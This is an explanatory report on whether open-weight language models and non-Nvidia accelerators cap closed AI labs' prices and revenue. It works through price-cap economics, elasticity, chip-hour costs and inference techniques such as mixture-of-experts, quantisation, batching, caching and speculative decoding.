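# Open-Weight Models, Non-Nvidia Chips and the Revenue of Closed AI Labs: The Evidence on Inference Cost and Hardware Dependence

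## What open weights, closed APIs and inference chips are

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots, coding assistants and most other products now sold as AI run on one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on machines they control and charge for access. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other companies, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download and run. Both kinds of model need costly chips, and Nvidia sells most of those.

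### Weights and licences

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values by adjusting them over many examples. An open-weight model has trained weights that people outside the company that trained it can download and run. A closed lab sells access to its best models through its own service and does not release their weights.

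Releasing weights is nearly irreversible. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a developer can remove the files from a download site, but users who already have them can keep sharing them. Those users can also adapt the model with their own data and run it without sending that data to the developer.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but most do not meet the definition set by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term. It requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found that none included the required information about training data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the research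 institute Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, among the groups that publish weights, data and code together.

The missing data matters little to price because nobody needs it to run a model, but the licence can matter a good deal more. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from any company that sells the model's output and earns above a threshold (for Muse Spark Open, $20 million a month across its whole business). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, explains that developers use these terms to claim a share of what resellers earn. A large reseller may owe a fee on top of the cost of its chips, although no court has tested the terms and Lambert expects many companies to ignore them.

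### Ways to use a model

Customers of a closed lab pay either a monthly subscription for an app or a usage-based charge for an API, which lets one program send text to another and get an answer back. API providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word.

Someone who wants an open-weight model has more choice. One option is a host, a company that runs open-weight models made by others and sells access by the token, much as a closed lab does. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to model providers, gives an idea of how many hosts there are. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of providers on the marketplace grew from 78 to 131 between December 2025 and November 2026, often with several competing to serve the same model.

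The other option is to run the model on one's own or rented machines, and how practical that is depends on the model's size. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025), the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models has 21 billion parameters and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which only a rack of specialised servers can hold in fast memory. The strongest open-weight models are therefore mostly usable only by companies with a data centre.

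A model can be available in more than one way at once. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reported that when Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026, customers could buy it through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock or download the weights and run them on their own hardware.

### What happens when a model runs

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. It starts with prefill, in which the chip processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of its tokens at once. For each token it stores some intermediate results, called the key-value cache.

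The model then writes its answer one token at a time, in a stage called decode. Each new token depends on those before it, so the chip has to go through the weights again for every token, reading the stored results as well. Output costs more than input mainly because the chip can process prompt tokens together in one pass but needs a separate pass for each answer token.

Caching saves prefill work by letting a server reuse stored results when a new request begins with text it has recently processed. It saves little when people type short questions, but much more with agents, programs in which a model works through a long job in many steps and receives the instructions, files and earlier results again at each step. *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, draws on 393 recorded sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The median request had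 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis kept only sessions with at least 20 requests, so the sample represents long jobs rather than AI use in general. In OpenRouter's broader data for October 2026, the average request from an agent had 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person.

OpenRouter also reports what its customers pay. On average, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached input token. At those ratios, the median request in the SemiAnalysis sessions would cost roughly seven times as much with nothing cached as with the whole prompt cached. The answer would account for about 1 per cent of the bill with nothing cached and 8 per cent with the whole prompt cached. Much of the competition over the cost of running agents is therefore about cheaply storing and rereading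 text the model has already processed.

### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are all accelerators. In this report, a non-Nvidia chip is any accelerator that Nvidia does not make.

In decode, an accelerator often spends its time waiting for data, though buyers tend to compare chips by operations per second. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). At one byte per parameter, the chip must fetch 37 gigabytes from memory to write one token. Suppose, for illustration, that it can fetch 4 trillion bytes a second and perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. Each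 parameter needs about two operations, so the arithmetic units could process about 13,500 tokens a second, but the memory could supply data for only 108. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. In practice a provider spreads a model of this size over several chips, which raises both token rates and leaves their ratio about the same.

Providers get round this by serving many users at once in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights helps produce a token for each of them. But each user's cache also takes up memory and has to be fetched, and larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. Interactivity is the speed at which one user receives output, in tokens per second. A provider that promises high interactivity gets fewer tokens out of each chip, so a claim that one chip is cheaper than another means little unless it specifies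 the interactivity. SemiAnalysis advises comparing systems at the same interactivity rather than at each system's highest total output.

Programmers wrote much early AI software using CUDA, Nvidia's software layer for programming its GPUs. Moving that software to another company's chip can mean rewriting and retuning it.

### Three meanings of "cheap"

Arguments about the cost of AI often go wrong because "cheap" can refer to three amounts. The list price is the published charge per million input or output tokens. The serving cost is what the provider spends to produce those tokens. It is roughly the chip-hour cost divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in an hour, where the chip-hour cost is the cost of owning or renting one accelerator for an hour, including its share of servers, power and buildings. The cost per task is what a buyer pays to complete one task, which depends on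 the price, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails.

Take three invented models, and for simplicity a single price for all tokens.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price per million tokens | $4 | $10 | $15 |
| Serving cost per million tokens | $3 | $2 | $6 |
| Tokens used per attempt | 500,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 2 | 4 in 5 | all |
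| Cost per finished task | $4 | $5 | $3 |

Model A has the lowest list price, B is the cheapest to serve, and C costs the least per completed task. The last row gives the cost per completed task, which is the list price times the tokens per attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. It assumes that the buyer notices failures and tries again, and it leaves out the time people spend checking. A buyer who chose by list price would pick A and pay a third more than with C. B's provider could cut its price to $6, match C on cost per task and still charge three times what the tokens cost it, while A's provider has almost no room to cut its price. Providers seldom publish their serving costs.

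Real models with lower list prices can also cost more to run. In Taboga's comparison from July 2026, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had lower list prices than xAI's Grok 4.5 for both input and output, but running the same tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2 and $640 with Grok 4.5. GLM-5.2 presumably used more tokens. The testers ran it at its "max" reasoning setting and Grok at "high", which may explain part of the gap. Both totals include the cost of wrong answers as well as right ones.

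Counting failed attempts can change a cost comparison considerably. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo cost $1.41 per task on Amazon's own software tests, about 10 per cent less than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at $1.58. Ergo also solved more of the tasks, 65.4 per cent against 58.6. If those averages include the failed attempts, Ergo cost about $2.16 per solved task and Kimi $2.70, a gap of 20 per cent. Amazon sells Ergo, and outsiders cannot rerun its tests.

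### Who the companies are

The table lists the main parties as of early December 2026, with examples of what each makes.

| Role | Main companies |
|---|---|
| Closed labs | OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse Wonder), xAI (Grok) |
| Open-weight developers, China | Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), MiniMax |
| Open-weight developers, US | Amazon (Ergo), Meta (Muse Spark Open), Nvidia (Nemotron), Thinking Machines Lab (Inkling), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma) |
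| Hosts | Amazon Bedrock, Together AI, Fireworks AI and many smaller companies |
| Chip designers | Nvidia and AMD (GPUs), Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), Huawei (Ascend), Cerebras, Groq |

The closed labs have the strongest models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index of test results. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best open-weight model from the US, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, since labs can have stronger models that they have not released.

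Several companies appear in more than one row, which makes it hard to divide the industry into open and closed labs, or into Nvidia and its competitors. Google is a closed lab, a cloud company and a chip designer, and it also gives away its smaller Gemma models. Amazon designs chips, rents out computing, hosts other companies' models and now publishes its own. Taboga notes that it has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta released its closed Muse Wonder and the downloadable Muse Spark Open within days of each other in October 2026. OpenAI sells GPT and in August 2025 released gpt-oss, its first open models since 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes training them with the same techniques as its closed reasoning models.

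Chip designers have reason to favor open weights, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips. Hugging Face is the main download site for open models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites a Hugging Face report that Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models there in the first seven months of 2026, many of them adapted to their own hardware. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion, as Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*.

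### The claims under test

The dispute over open weights and rival chips comes down to three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

1. Downloadable models limit what closed labs can charge. The limit would take the form of a price cap, the highest price a closed lab can charge before a buyer does better with an open-weight model. Economic theory sets out when such a cap exists, and price lists, usage records and surveys of buyers help to show whether it binds.
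2. Non-Nvidia chips make inference cheaper and end AI companies' dependence on Nvidia. Cost calculations, hardware benchmarks and vendors' claims bear on the cost, while the evidence on dependence comes from suppliers' accounts and from compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years.
3. Open weights and rival chips together reduce closed labs' revenue. Company accounts record that revenue, usage records help to explain it, and share prices reflect what investors expect of it. Lower prices alone would not settle the matter, because revenue also depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in use for a one per cent change in price. A closed lab that halves its prices still earns more if its customers then use more than twice as many tokens.

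## Theory: how a downloadable rival limits a closed lab's price

Any company with suitable chips and the right licence can sell the output of an open-weight model. Companies that sell the same model have to compete on price, which gives a closed lab's customers a low-priced alternative. How far that alternative limits the lab's price depends on how good the open model is and how hard it is to switch.

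### Why hosts' prices fall towards serving cost

Suppose a host charges $6 per million tokens for a model that costs $4 to serve. A second host can download the same weights, rent the same chips and charge $5.50. The first host has to respond or lose customers, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $4. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Pass (2026) uses a compact version of it to model blockchains in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*. A provider's profit on one unit of computing is p − e, where p is the price of the resulting inference and e is the full cost of running the chip, including rent and electricity. New providers enter and push the price down while p exceeds e, and providers leave while p is below e, so the price settles at p = e. Taboga similarly argues that once DeepSeek R1's weights were public, the cost of renting accelerators bounded its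 price and no single vendor could set it.

Hosts of the same open-weight model offer different levels of service. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that list prices varied less between hosts than speed, the length of text a host accepts and the way it handles errors. A fast and reliable host can probably charge somewhat more than the cheapest one. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that nobody can store or resell a token, and that serving cost falls with larger batches only until the hardware runs out. Hosts cannot build up stock in quiet hours, so prices can stay above cost for as long as chips are scarce. A licence like Kimi K3's may also require hosts to pay the developer a royalty. The theory therefore predicts a price near serving cost plus any royalty, but only where chips are available.

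### The price cap

An open model's low price can benefit buyers who never use it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, argues that open weights limit what closed providers can charge for a given quality "even in the absence of user migration". It draws on bargaining theory, in which a buyer accepts a deal only if it beats the best alternative, so a better alternative forces the seller to offer better terms. The analyst Nick Patience makes the same argument in *Patience on AI* (2026), writing that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". The survey's example is China, where industry reports describe DeepSeek as the anchor for API prices since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to it. Serving costs were falling in the same period, so the example is weaker evidence than the bargaining argument.

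To find the cap for one task, compare what the buyer gets from each model. With the closed model, the buyer gets the value of the finished work minus the price of the tokens. With the open model, the buyer gets the value of that model's work, minus the price of its tokens, minus the cost of switching. The buyer stays with the closed lab as long as

V(closed) − P(closed) × T(closed) ≥ V(open) − P(open) × T(open) − S

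where V is the value of the work, P the price per token, T the number of tokens the task takes and S the switching cost. Rearranging gives the price cap:

**closed price × closed tokens ≤ open price × open tokens + value of better quality + cost of switching**

Suppose an open model needs 2 million output tokens for a task, at $4.40 per million, so the task costs $8.80, ignoring input tokens. The closed model's better work is worth an extra $10 to the buyer, perhaps because someone spends less time correcting it, and switching to the open model would cost $1. The closed lab can then charge up to $19.80 for the task. If its model needs only 1 million tokens, that is $19.80 per million, or 4.5 times the open price. If it needs half a million, the lab can charge $39.60 per million. A large gap between list prices therefore doesn't show that the open model has stopped limiting what the closed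 lab can charge.

| Change from the example | Open model's tokens | Better quality | Switching | Cap per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.80 | $10 | $1 | $19.80 |
| Quality gap shrinks to $3 | $8.80 | $3 | $1 | $12.80 |
| Open model needs 3 million tokens | $13.20 | $10 | $1 | $24.20 |
| Hosts halve their price | $4.40 | $10 | $1 | $15.40 |
| Equal quality, free switching | $8.80 | $0 | $0 | $8.80 |

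Halving the open model's price lowers the cap by only 22 per cent in this example, because quality makes up about half of the cap. The cap is higher if the open model uses more tokens or often fails, since the buyer pays for the extra tokens and the failed attempts. Failed attempts belong in the token count, and including them under quality as well would count them twice.

The value of better quality is the hardest term to measure, and it varies greatly between tasks. A better model may be worth nothing extra for summarising a short email, but hundreds of dollars when it finds a bug that would take an engineer a day. Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects in June 2026 that the largest debate about open and closed models is whether users will keep paying much more for the best closed ones. Coding agents were the first large market where users paid that premium.

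Switching costs are mostly one-off, so the cost per task falls as a buyer runs more tasks. A company that spends $10,000 on moving pays $1 a task over 10,000 tasks and 10 cents over 100,000. Other things equal, the price cap is therefore lowest for the heaviest users. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) says moving is expensive for businesses because of systems designed around one provider, data that is awkward to move, and tools built for a particular model. It also notes that companies increasingly put a routing layer between their software and the models, which may reduce these costs.

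The cap has no effect on a lab that already charges less. Another closed lab may set a lower limit, which the same formula gives from that lab's price and quality.

### A rival can raise the list price

Buyers differ in how much they will pay, so a lab with a single price has to choose which ones to keep. Suppose there are 100 routine tasks and 100 demanding ones, and ignore serving costs. Before any open model exists, buyers will pay up to $25 for each routine task and up to $45 for each demanding one. The lab earns the most by charging $25, which brings in $5,000 from all 200 tasks. At $45 it would sell only the demanding tasks, for $4,500.

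Now suppose the open model becomes available at $8.80 a task, with a switching cost of $1. The closed model's quality is worth an extra $1 on routine tasks and an extra $30 on demanding ones, so buyers will pay the lab up to $10.80 for a routine task and $39.80 for a demanding one. To keep all its buyers, the lab would have to charge $10.80, and it would earn $2,160. It earns $3,980 by charging $39.80 and losing the routine buyers. Its price is then 59 per cent higher than before the open model arrived, and its revenue is 20 per cent lower.

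Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes roughly this outcome, with Chinese labs threatening to turn American models into expensive niche products. A lab can reduce the effect by offering routine buyers a cheaper second model, and Taboga notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell families of models at different prices and speeds. A rise in one closed model's price does not show that open-weight competition is weak.

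### What the formal models assume and predict

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how a lab behaves when it knows a rival is coming. In the first period, an incumbent lab sells access to its model to a company that adapts it and builds an application on it. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much it publishes that makes adaptation easier. A second lab then offers an equally capable model at the low fee.

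Two forces act on the application company. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to go on adapting that model. But whatever the incumbent has published also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. When both labs charge the low fee, the company stays if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is its use of the model in the first period, k is how much each unit of use reduces later adaptation costs, and η₁ is the incumbent's openness. The incumbent then has three possible strategies:

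- **Harvest**, when learning is weak: charge the high fee, publish everything and accept losing the customer.
- **Defend**, when learning is stronger: charge the high fee but publish less, so that the customer stays.
- **Dominate**, when learning is stronger still: charge the low fee from the start, so that the customer uses the model heavily and builds up experience with it.

An incumbent that keeps its customer always charges the low fee once the rival has arrived. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations the high fee is 2.5 and the low fee 0.5, so a lab that chose Defend would cut its fee by 80%. This result is nearly assumed, because the paper fixes the rival's fee, makes the two models equally capable and studies only cases in which learning is too weak to keep a customer at the high fee. These assumptions set the value of better quality in the price cap to zero and keep switching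 costs small.

Under Dominate, the prospect of a rival lowers the price before the rival exists. A rule that forced the lab to publish everything could undo this by making the rival so easy to adopt that the lab would stop trying to keep the customer and instead charge the high fee while it could. Xu and colleagues call the outcome an "openness trap" when the early loss of welfare exceeds the later gain. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

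He and colleagues do not solve a model of this kind but describe a market in which buyers minimise the sum of four costs: producing tokens, waiting for them, changing provider and complying with rules. They predict that the price of tokens will approach that of a commodity, while providers earn their profits on features around the model, such as its tool-calling format or its memory of a customer's work.

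All of these arguments assume that someone keeps publishing good models. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, compares the market with one in which a monopolist behaves well because competitors could easily enter. Alderson expects that a great many customers would leave if the leading labs raised prices fivefold overnight, but concedes that the theory assumes almost no sunk costs, whereas training a frontier model has large ones. The theory fits companies that host open models much better, since they can enter without training anything, but it does not explain why developers would keep paying for the training. As evidence that open weights are becoming less available, Alderson cites tighter licences, Alibaba's decision to offer some models only through its API, and Meta's decision to stop releasing weights, which Meta has since reversed with Muse Spark Open.

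### The reply: buyers purchase a service

Taboga makes the strongest case against the idea that open weights will destroy closed labs' profits. Customers buy a working service, Taboga argues, and the model is only one input to it. A deployed service also needs:

- a harness, the software that builds prompts, calls the model repeatedly and handles failures;
- tools the model can use, such as a web browser or a place to run code;
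- search systems that supply current or private information;
- enough chips to answer quickly and reliably;
- contractual promises about uptime, security and the handling of data.

Publishing weights transfers none of these. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity, which shows how much the fourth can matter. The last may decide the purchase for a bank or a hospital, since a downloaded model comes with no vendor to sign a contract or accept liability.

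This argument is compatible with the price cap. Better tools and firmer guarantees increase the value of the closed lab's product, and customers who have built their work around them face higher switching costs. Taboga is in effect claiming that the added value and the switching costs are large and will stay large.

But other companies can supply most of this list. Amazon sells open-weight models through its cloud, backed by a contract and its own chips. Once the weights are out, other hosts can run a model even if its developer is short of chips. Independent companies also write harnesses, some of which work with several models. According to Patience, Google's Gemini agent picks a model for each job and can choose Anthropic's Claude as well as Gemini. Patience argues that whoever chooses the model owns the customer relationship. Profits could therefore move from models to tools, as Taboga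 expects, and end up with companies other than the labs. Labs that own popular tools, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, seem better placed than those that mainly sell tokens through an API.

### The precedent of open-source software

Taboga draws a comparison with the 1990s, when free software such as Linux spread and established vendors feared for their profits. Three decades later, free and proprietary software both make money, and Taboga gives four reasons why.

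First, free and closed software served different users. Free software suited organisations with strong engineering teams that wanted to inspect and change the code, while most others wanted a finished product with support. Open weights likewise need accelerators and specialist staff. Second, closed vendors moved into databases, security, consulting and other services around their products. Third, free components made it cheaper to build things, which increased demand for the products used alongside them. For example, free web-server software helped to create the commercial internet, which needed databases and later cloud computing. Fourth, some of the old vendors adopted free software themselves. Microsoft, once hostile to Linux, came to support it on its cloud, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free competitor to its own database.

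Taboga puts two limits on the comparison with open-source software. First, volunteers built and shared that software, whereas companies produce open weights through expensive training runs and publish them for strategic reasons, so they can stop publishing when their strategy changes. Second, and more important for closed labs, firms whose main product became free lost money even though the software industry as a whole prospered. Taboga adds that a lab that depends heavily on selling access to models may see its margins shrink before it has built up other businesses, and that a future open model could overtake the closed ones.

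### What a price cut does to revenue

The third of Taboga's reasons, growing demand, depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If price elasticity, written ε, is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies use by 2^ε and revenue by 2^(ε − 1). Suppose a lab sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and each million costs $4 to serve. It earns $1,000 and keeps $600 after serving costs. This is what happens if it cuts its price to $5:

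| Elasticity | Tokens sold (millions) | Revenue | Left after serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | $707 | $141 |
| 1 | 200 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 1.5 | 283 | $1,414 | $283 |

After a price cut, revenue falls if elasticity is below one, stays the same if it is one and rises if it is above one. Profit is harder to protect. To keep its $600 profit, the lab would have to sell six times as many tokens, which requires an elasticity of about 2.6. If a price cap forces a lab to cut its price, the lab can easily report record revenue while its margin shrinks.

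### The Jevons argument

Many people in the industry expect cheaper tokens to raise total spending. They cite William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal because people would find more uses for cheaper power. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this idea to AI, claiming that each tenfold fall in the cost of tokens expands the market more than tenfold.

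This is the same as saying that elasticity is above one. Below that, people will still use more tokens when the price falls, but they will spend less on them. Jevons' claim that using a resource more efficiently raises its total consumption needs the same condition. If a new method halves both the computing per token and the price, total computing rises only if people use more than twice as many tokens. Pass assumes an elasticity above one. *State of AI* (2026), an early study of OpenRouter's traffic, found weak price elasticity, but it compared different models at different prices and did not follow customers through a price cut.

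*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies the Jevons argument to the use of AI for evaluating work, gives three conditions under which the argument should hold. Costs must fall a lot, there must be plenty of work that people would do if it were cheaper, and the other costs of that work must not dominate. To illustrate the last condition, suppose a task costs $10, of which $2 goes on tokens and $8 on a person checking the result. Halving the token price reduces the total to $9. Even if demand for such tasks has an elasticity of 2, people will do only 23 per cent more of them, and spending on tokens will fall by 38 per cent. The Jevons argument is therefore more convincing for agents that work with little supervision than for work that people check line by line.

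Taboga sees the paradox in Nvidia's quarterly revenue, which nearly doubled while tokens became cheaper, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Models also improved and agents became common over that year, so lower prices were only one of several reasons for the growth.

Higher total spending would not necessarily help closed labs. If spending on AI models rose by 40 per cent while closed labs' share of it fell from 60 to 40 per cent, their revenue would fall by about 7 per cent.

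### Who gains from a cheaper chip

Nvidia earns a high margin on each chip, so a cheaper rival chip could save its customers a lot of money. How much of that saving a closed lab keeps depends on who else can buy the rival chip.

If the lab charges the full $19.80 cap in the earlier task and spends $6 on serving it, it keeps $13.80. A new chip then cuts everyone's serving costs by a quarter. Hosts compete their price down from $4.40 to $3.30 per million tokens, so the open model's cost for the task falls to $6.60 and the cap falls to $17.60. The lab's serving cost falls to $4.50, which leaves it with $13.10, 70 cents less than before. The customer pays $2.20 less. The lab loses in this example because the open model uses more computing per task, so the new chip reduces the open model's cost by more than the lab's. A lab whose model costs more to serve than the open one would gain.

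If only the lab has the chip, the cap stays at $19.80 and the lab keeps the whole $1.50 saving. This gives a lab or its cloud partner a good reason to design its own chip, even one no better than Nvidia's. In an intermediate case, the chip vendor responds by cutting its own price. A credible rival chip limits the vendor's price much as an open model limits a lab's, with the work of moving software away from CUDA as the switching cost. Buyers can then save money without buying any rival chips, and hosts that use the vendor's chips save along with the labs.

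Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, reach a result more favorable to the lab. In their model, cheaper computing always raises the profit of the company that provides the AI model and always benefits consumers. The companies that build applications on the AI model can lose, because cheaper adaptation leads them into costly competition over quality. But the analysis assumes a single provider, with no chip vendor and no open-weight rival to limit its price, and computing costs arise only when the provider adapts its model to a customer's data.

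Sellers at each level do best when whatever else their customers need alongside their product is cheap. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed a public letter supporting open weights, and suggested that the signatories probably saw open models as a source of demand. Closed labs likewise benefit from cheap chips, provided that competing hosts do not get the same discount.

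## Calculations: what it costs to produce a token

Under a price cap, a closed lab's profit depends on how cheaply it can serve its model. Outsiders usually have to calculate that cost from three inputs:

**cost per million tokens = chip-hour cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per chip × share of time in use)**

The part in brackets is the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour. A chip that costs $2 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second makes 7.2 million tokens in an hour of constant use, at a cost of about $0.28 per million. If customers keep it busy only 30 per cent of the time, the cost rises to about $0.93 per million, because an idle chip costs its owner almost as much as a busy one. Doubling the share of time the chip is in use saves as much as switching to a chip twice as fast at the same hourly cost.

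### What an hour of a chip costs

An owner's cost per chip-hour includes the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, interest, and a share of servers, power and buildings. The working life is a guess, and it strongly affects the result. According to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from SemiAnalysis, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can cost $3.3 million, or about $45,800 a chip. That comes to $1.05 an hour over five years and $1.74 over three, before electricity, buildings and interest. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs B300 每美元性能*, a comparison of performance per dollar, puts the full cost to a large cloud company at $1.95 an hour for Nvidia's B200 and $2.34 for its B300, based on price surveys from August 2025.

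A company that designs its own chips avoids paying a vendor's margin. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75 per cent, which means customers pay $4 for every $1 Nvidia spends on making the product. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* estimates that Ironwood, a recent Google TPU, has a total cost of ownership of about $1.03 an hour for Google, and more for a customer such as Anthropic, which has to cover Google's margin. In one SemiAnalysis test, Ironwood produced 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the customer's cost and 77 per cent more at Google's, which implies that the customer pays about $1.21 an hour. The lower figure is the right one for estimating what Gemini costs Google to serve, and the higher one for deciding whether another lab should move to TPUs.

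### Techniques that produce more tokens per chip

Because memory is the bottleneck in decode, most of these techniques either fetch less data per token or share each fetch among more tokens.

**Using part of the model.** DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their parameters belong to groups called experts, and a small router picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token. Each model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth of what using all of them would take.

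The saving on memory is smaller, because different users' tokens need different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the share of experts that a batch of b users needs as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where s is the ratio of all experts to active ones, here 32. If the router spreads its choices evenly, one user needs 3 per cent of the experts, 32 users need 64 per cent and 128 users need 98 per cent. Patel and colleagues measured 50 to 60 per cent at around 32 users.

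Providers respond by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip fetches only a few experts and uses them to produce tokens for many users. This requires fast links between chips. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a chip with the same processor design in an 8-chip server. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage almost disappeared because the batches were too small to need the links.

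**Lower precision.** A weight stored in 4 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 8, so the chip can fetch it in half the time. Patel and colleagues found Nvidia's GB300 rack up to 65 times faster than the older H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times faster when the rack used 4-bit numbers. That suggests lower precision made the rack about 50% faster, although the two peaks may occur at different levels of interactivity. R1 scored very slightly worse at 4 bits on a test of school mathematics, but the test is too easy to show much about harder work.

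**Larger batches.** If memory is the only limit, doubling the batch halves the cost per token. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) assumes a batch of 64, which it calls a placeholder. A batch of 128 would halve every dollar cost it reports but leave the ratios between models unchanged. The saving stops once the arithmetic units are fully busy. In Erdil's simplest model, this happens at a batch of about 300 on an H100, and a larger batch only slows responses for every user.

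Real servers reach the trade-off earlier, since each user's cache also has to be read from memory. The first two columns below are SemiAnalysis' figures for R1 on the B200, using 8-bit numbers and prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. The last two come from the cost formula, assuming $1.95 an hour and full use.

| Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Implied tokens per second per chip | Implied users per chip |
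|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | $0.66 | 821 | 10.5 |
| 143 | $2.16 | 251 | 1.8 |
| 207 | $5.80 | 93 | 0.5 |

Generating tokens 2.7 times faster costs 8.8 times as much. Closed labs also charge customers more for speed. OpenAI offers its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

**Separate chips for prefill and decode.** Arithmetic limits prefill, and memory limits decode. When one chip does both, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Many providers now give each stage its own group of chips and send the cache across the network, about 500 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt in R1. Patel and colleagues found that separating the stages produced more tokens per chip at almost all speeds on Nvidia hardware. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only when each user received tokens slowly. They attribute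 this to AMD's software. They do not give a single figure for the gain.

**Caching.** On one day in February 2025, 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens in DeepSeek's service came from the cache, so the chips had to process only 44 per cent of the input. OpenAI designs its agents to raise its share of cached input. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), its agent software adds text only to the end of a conversation and lists its tools in a fixed order, so that each request starts with the same text as the previous one.

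In **speculative decoding**, a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. The server keeps the guesses up to the first rejected one, replaces that one and starts again. The checking rule keeps the output statistically the same as if the main model had written it alone. If the draft model makes four guesses at a time and each has a 0.8 probability of being accepted, one pass yields on average (1 − 0.8⁴) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about 3 tokens.

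Erdil calculated that this would make Meta's Llama 3 70B 66 per cent faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. The measured gains for R1 are larger. R1 makes its own guesses, using extra output layers that DeepSeek trained with the rest of the model. Patel and colleagues found that turning this feature on cut the cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one configuration. At 150 tokens a second per user, on a GB300 rack, it cut the cost from about $2.35 to $0.11. The second gain is so large because small batches leave most of the arithmetic units idle, and checking guesses uses them.

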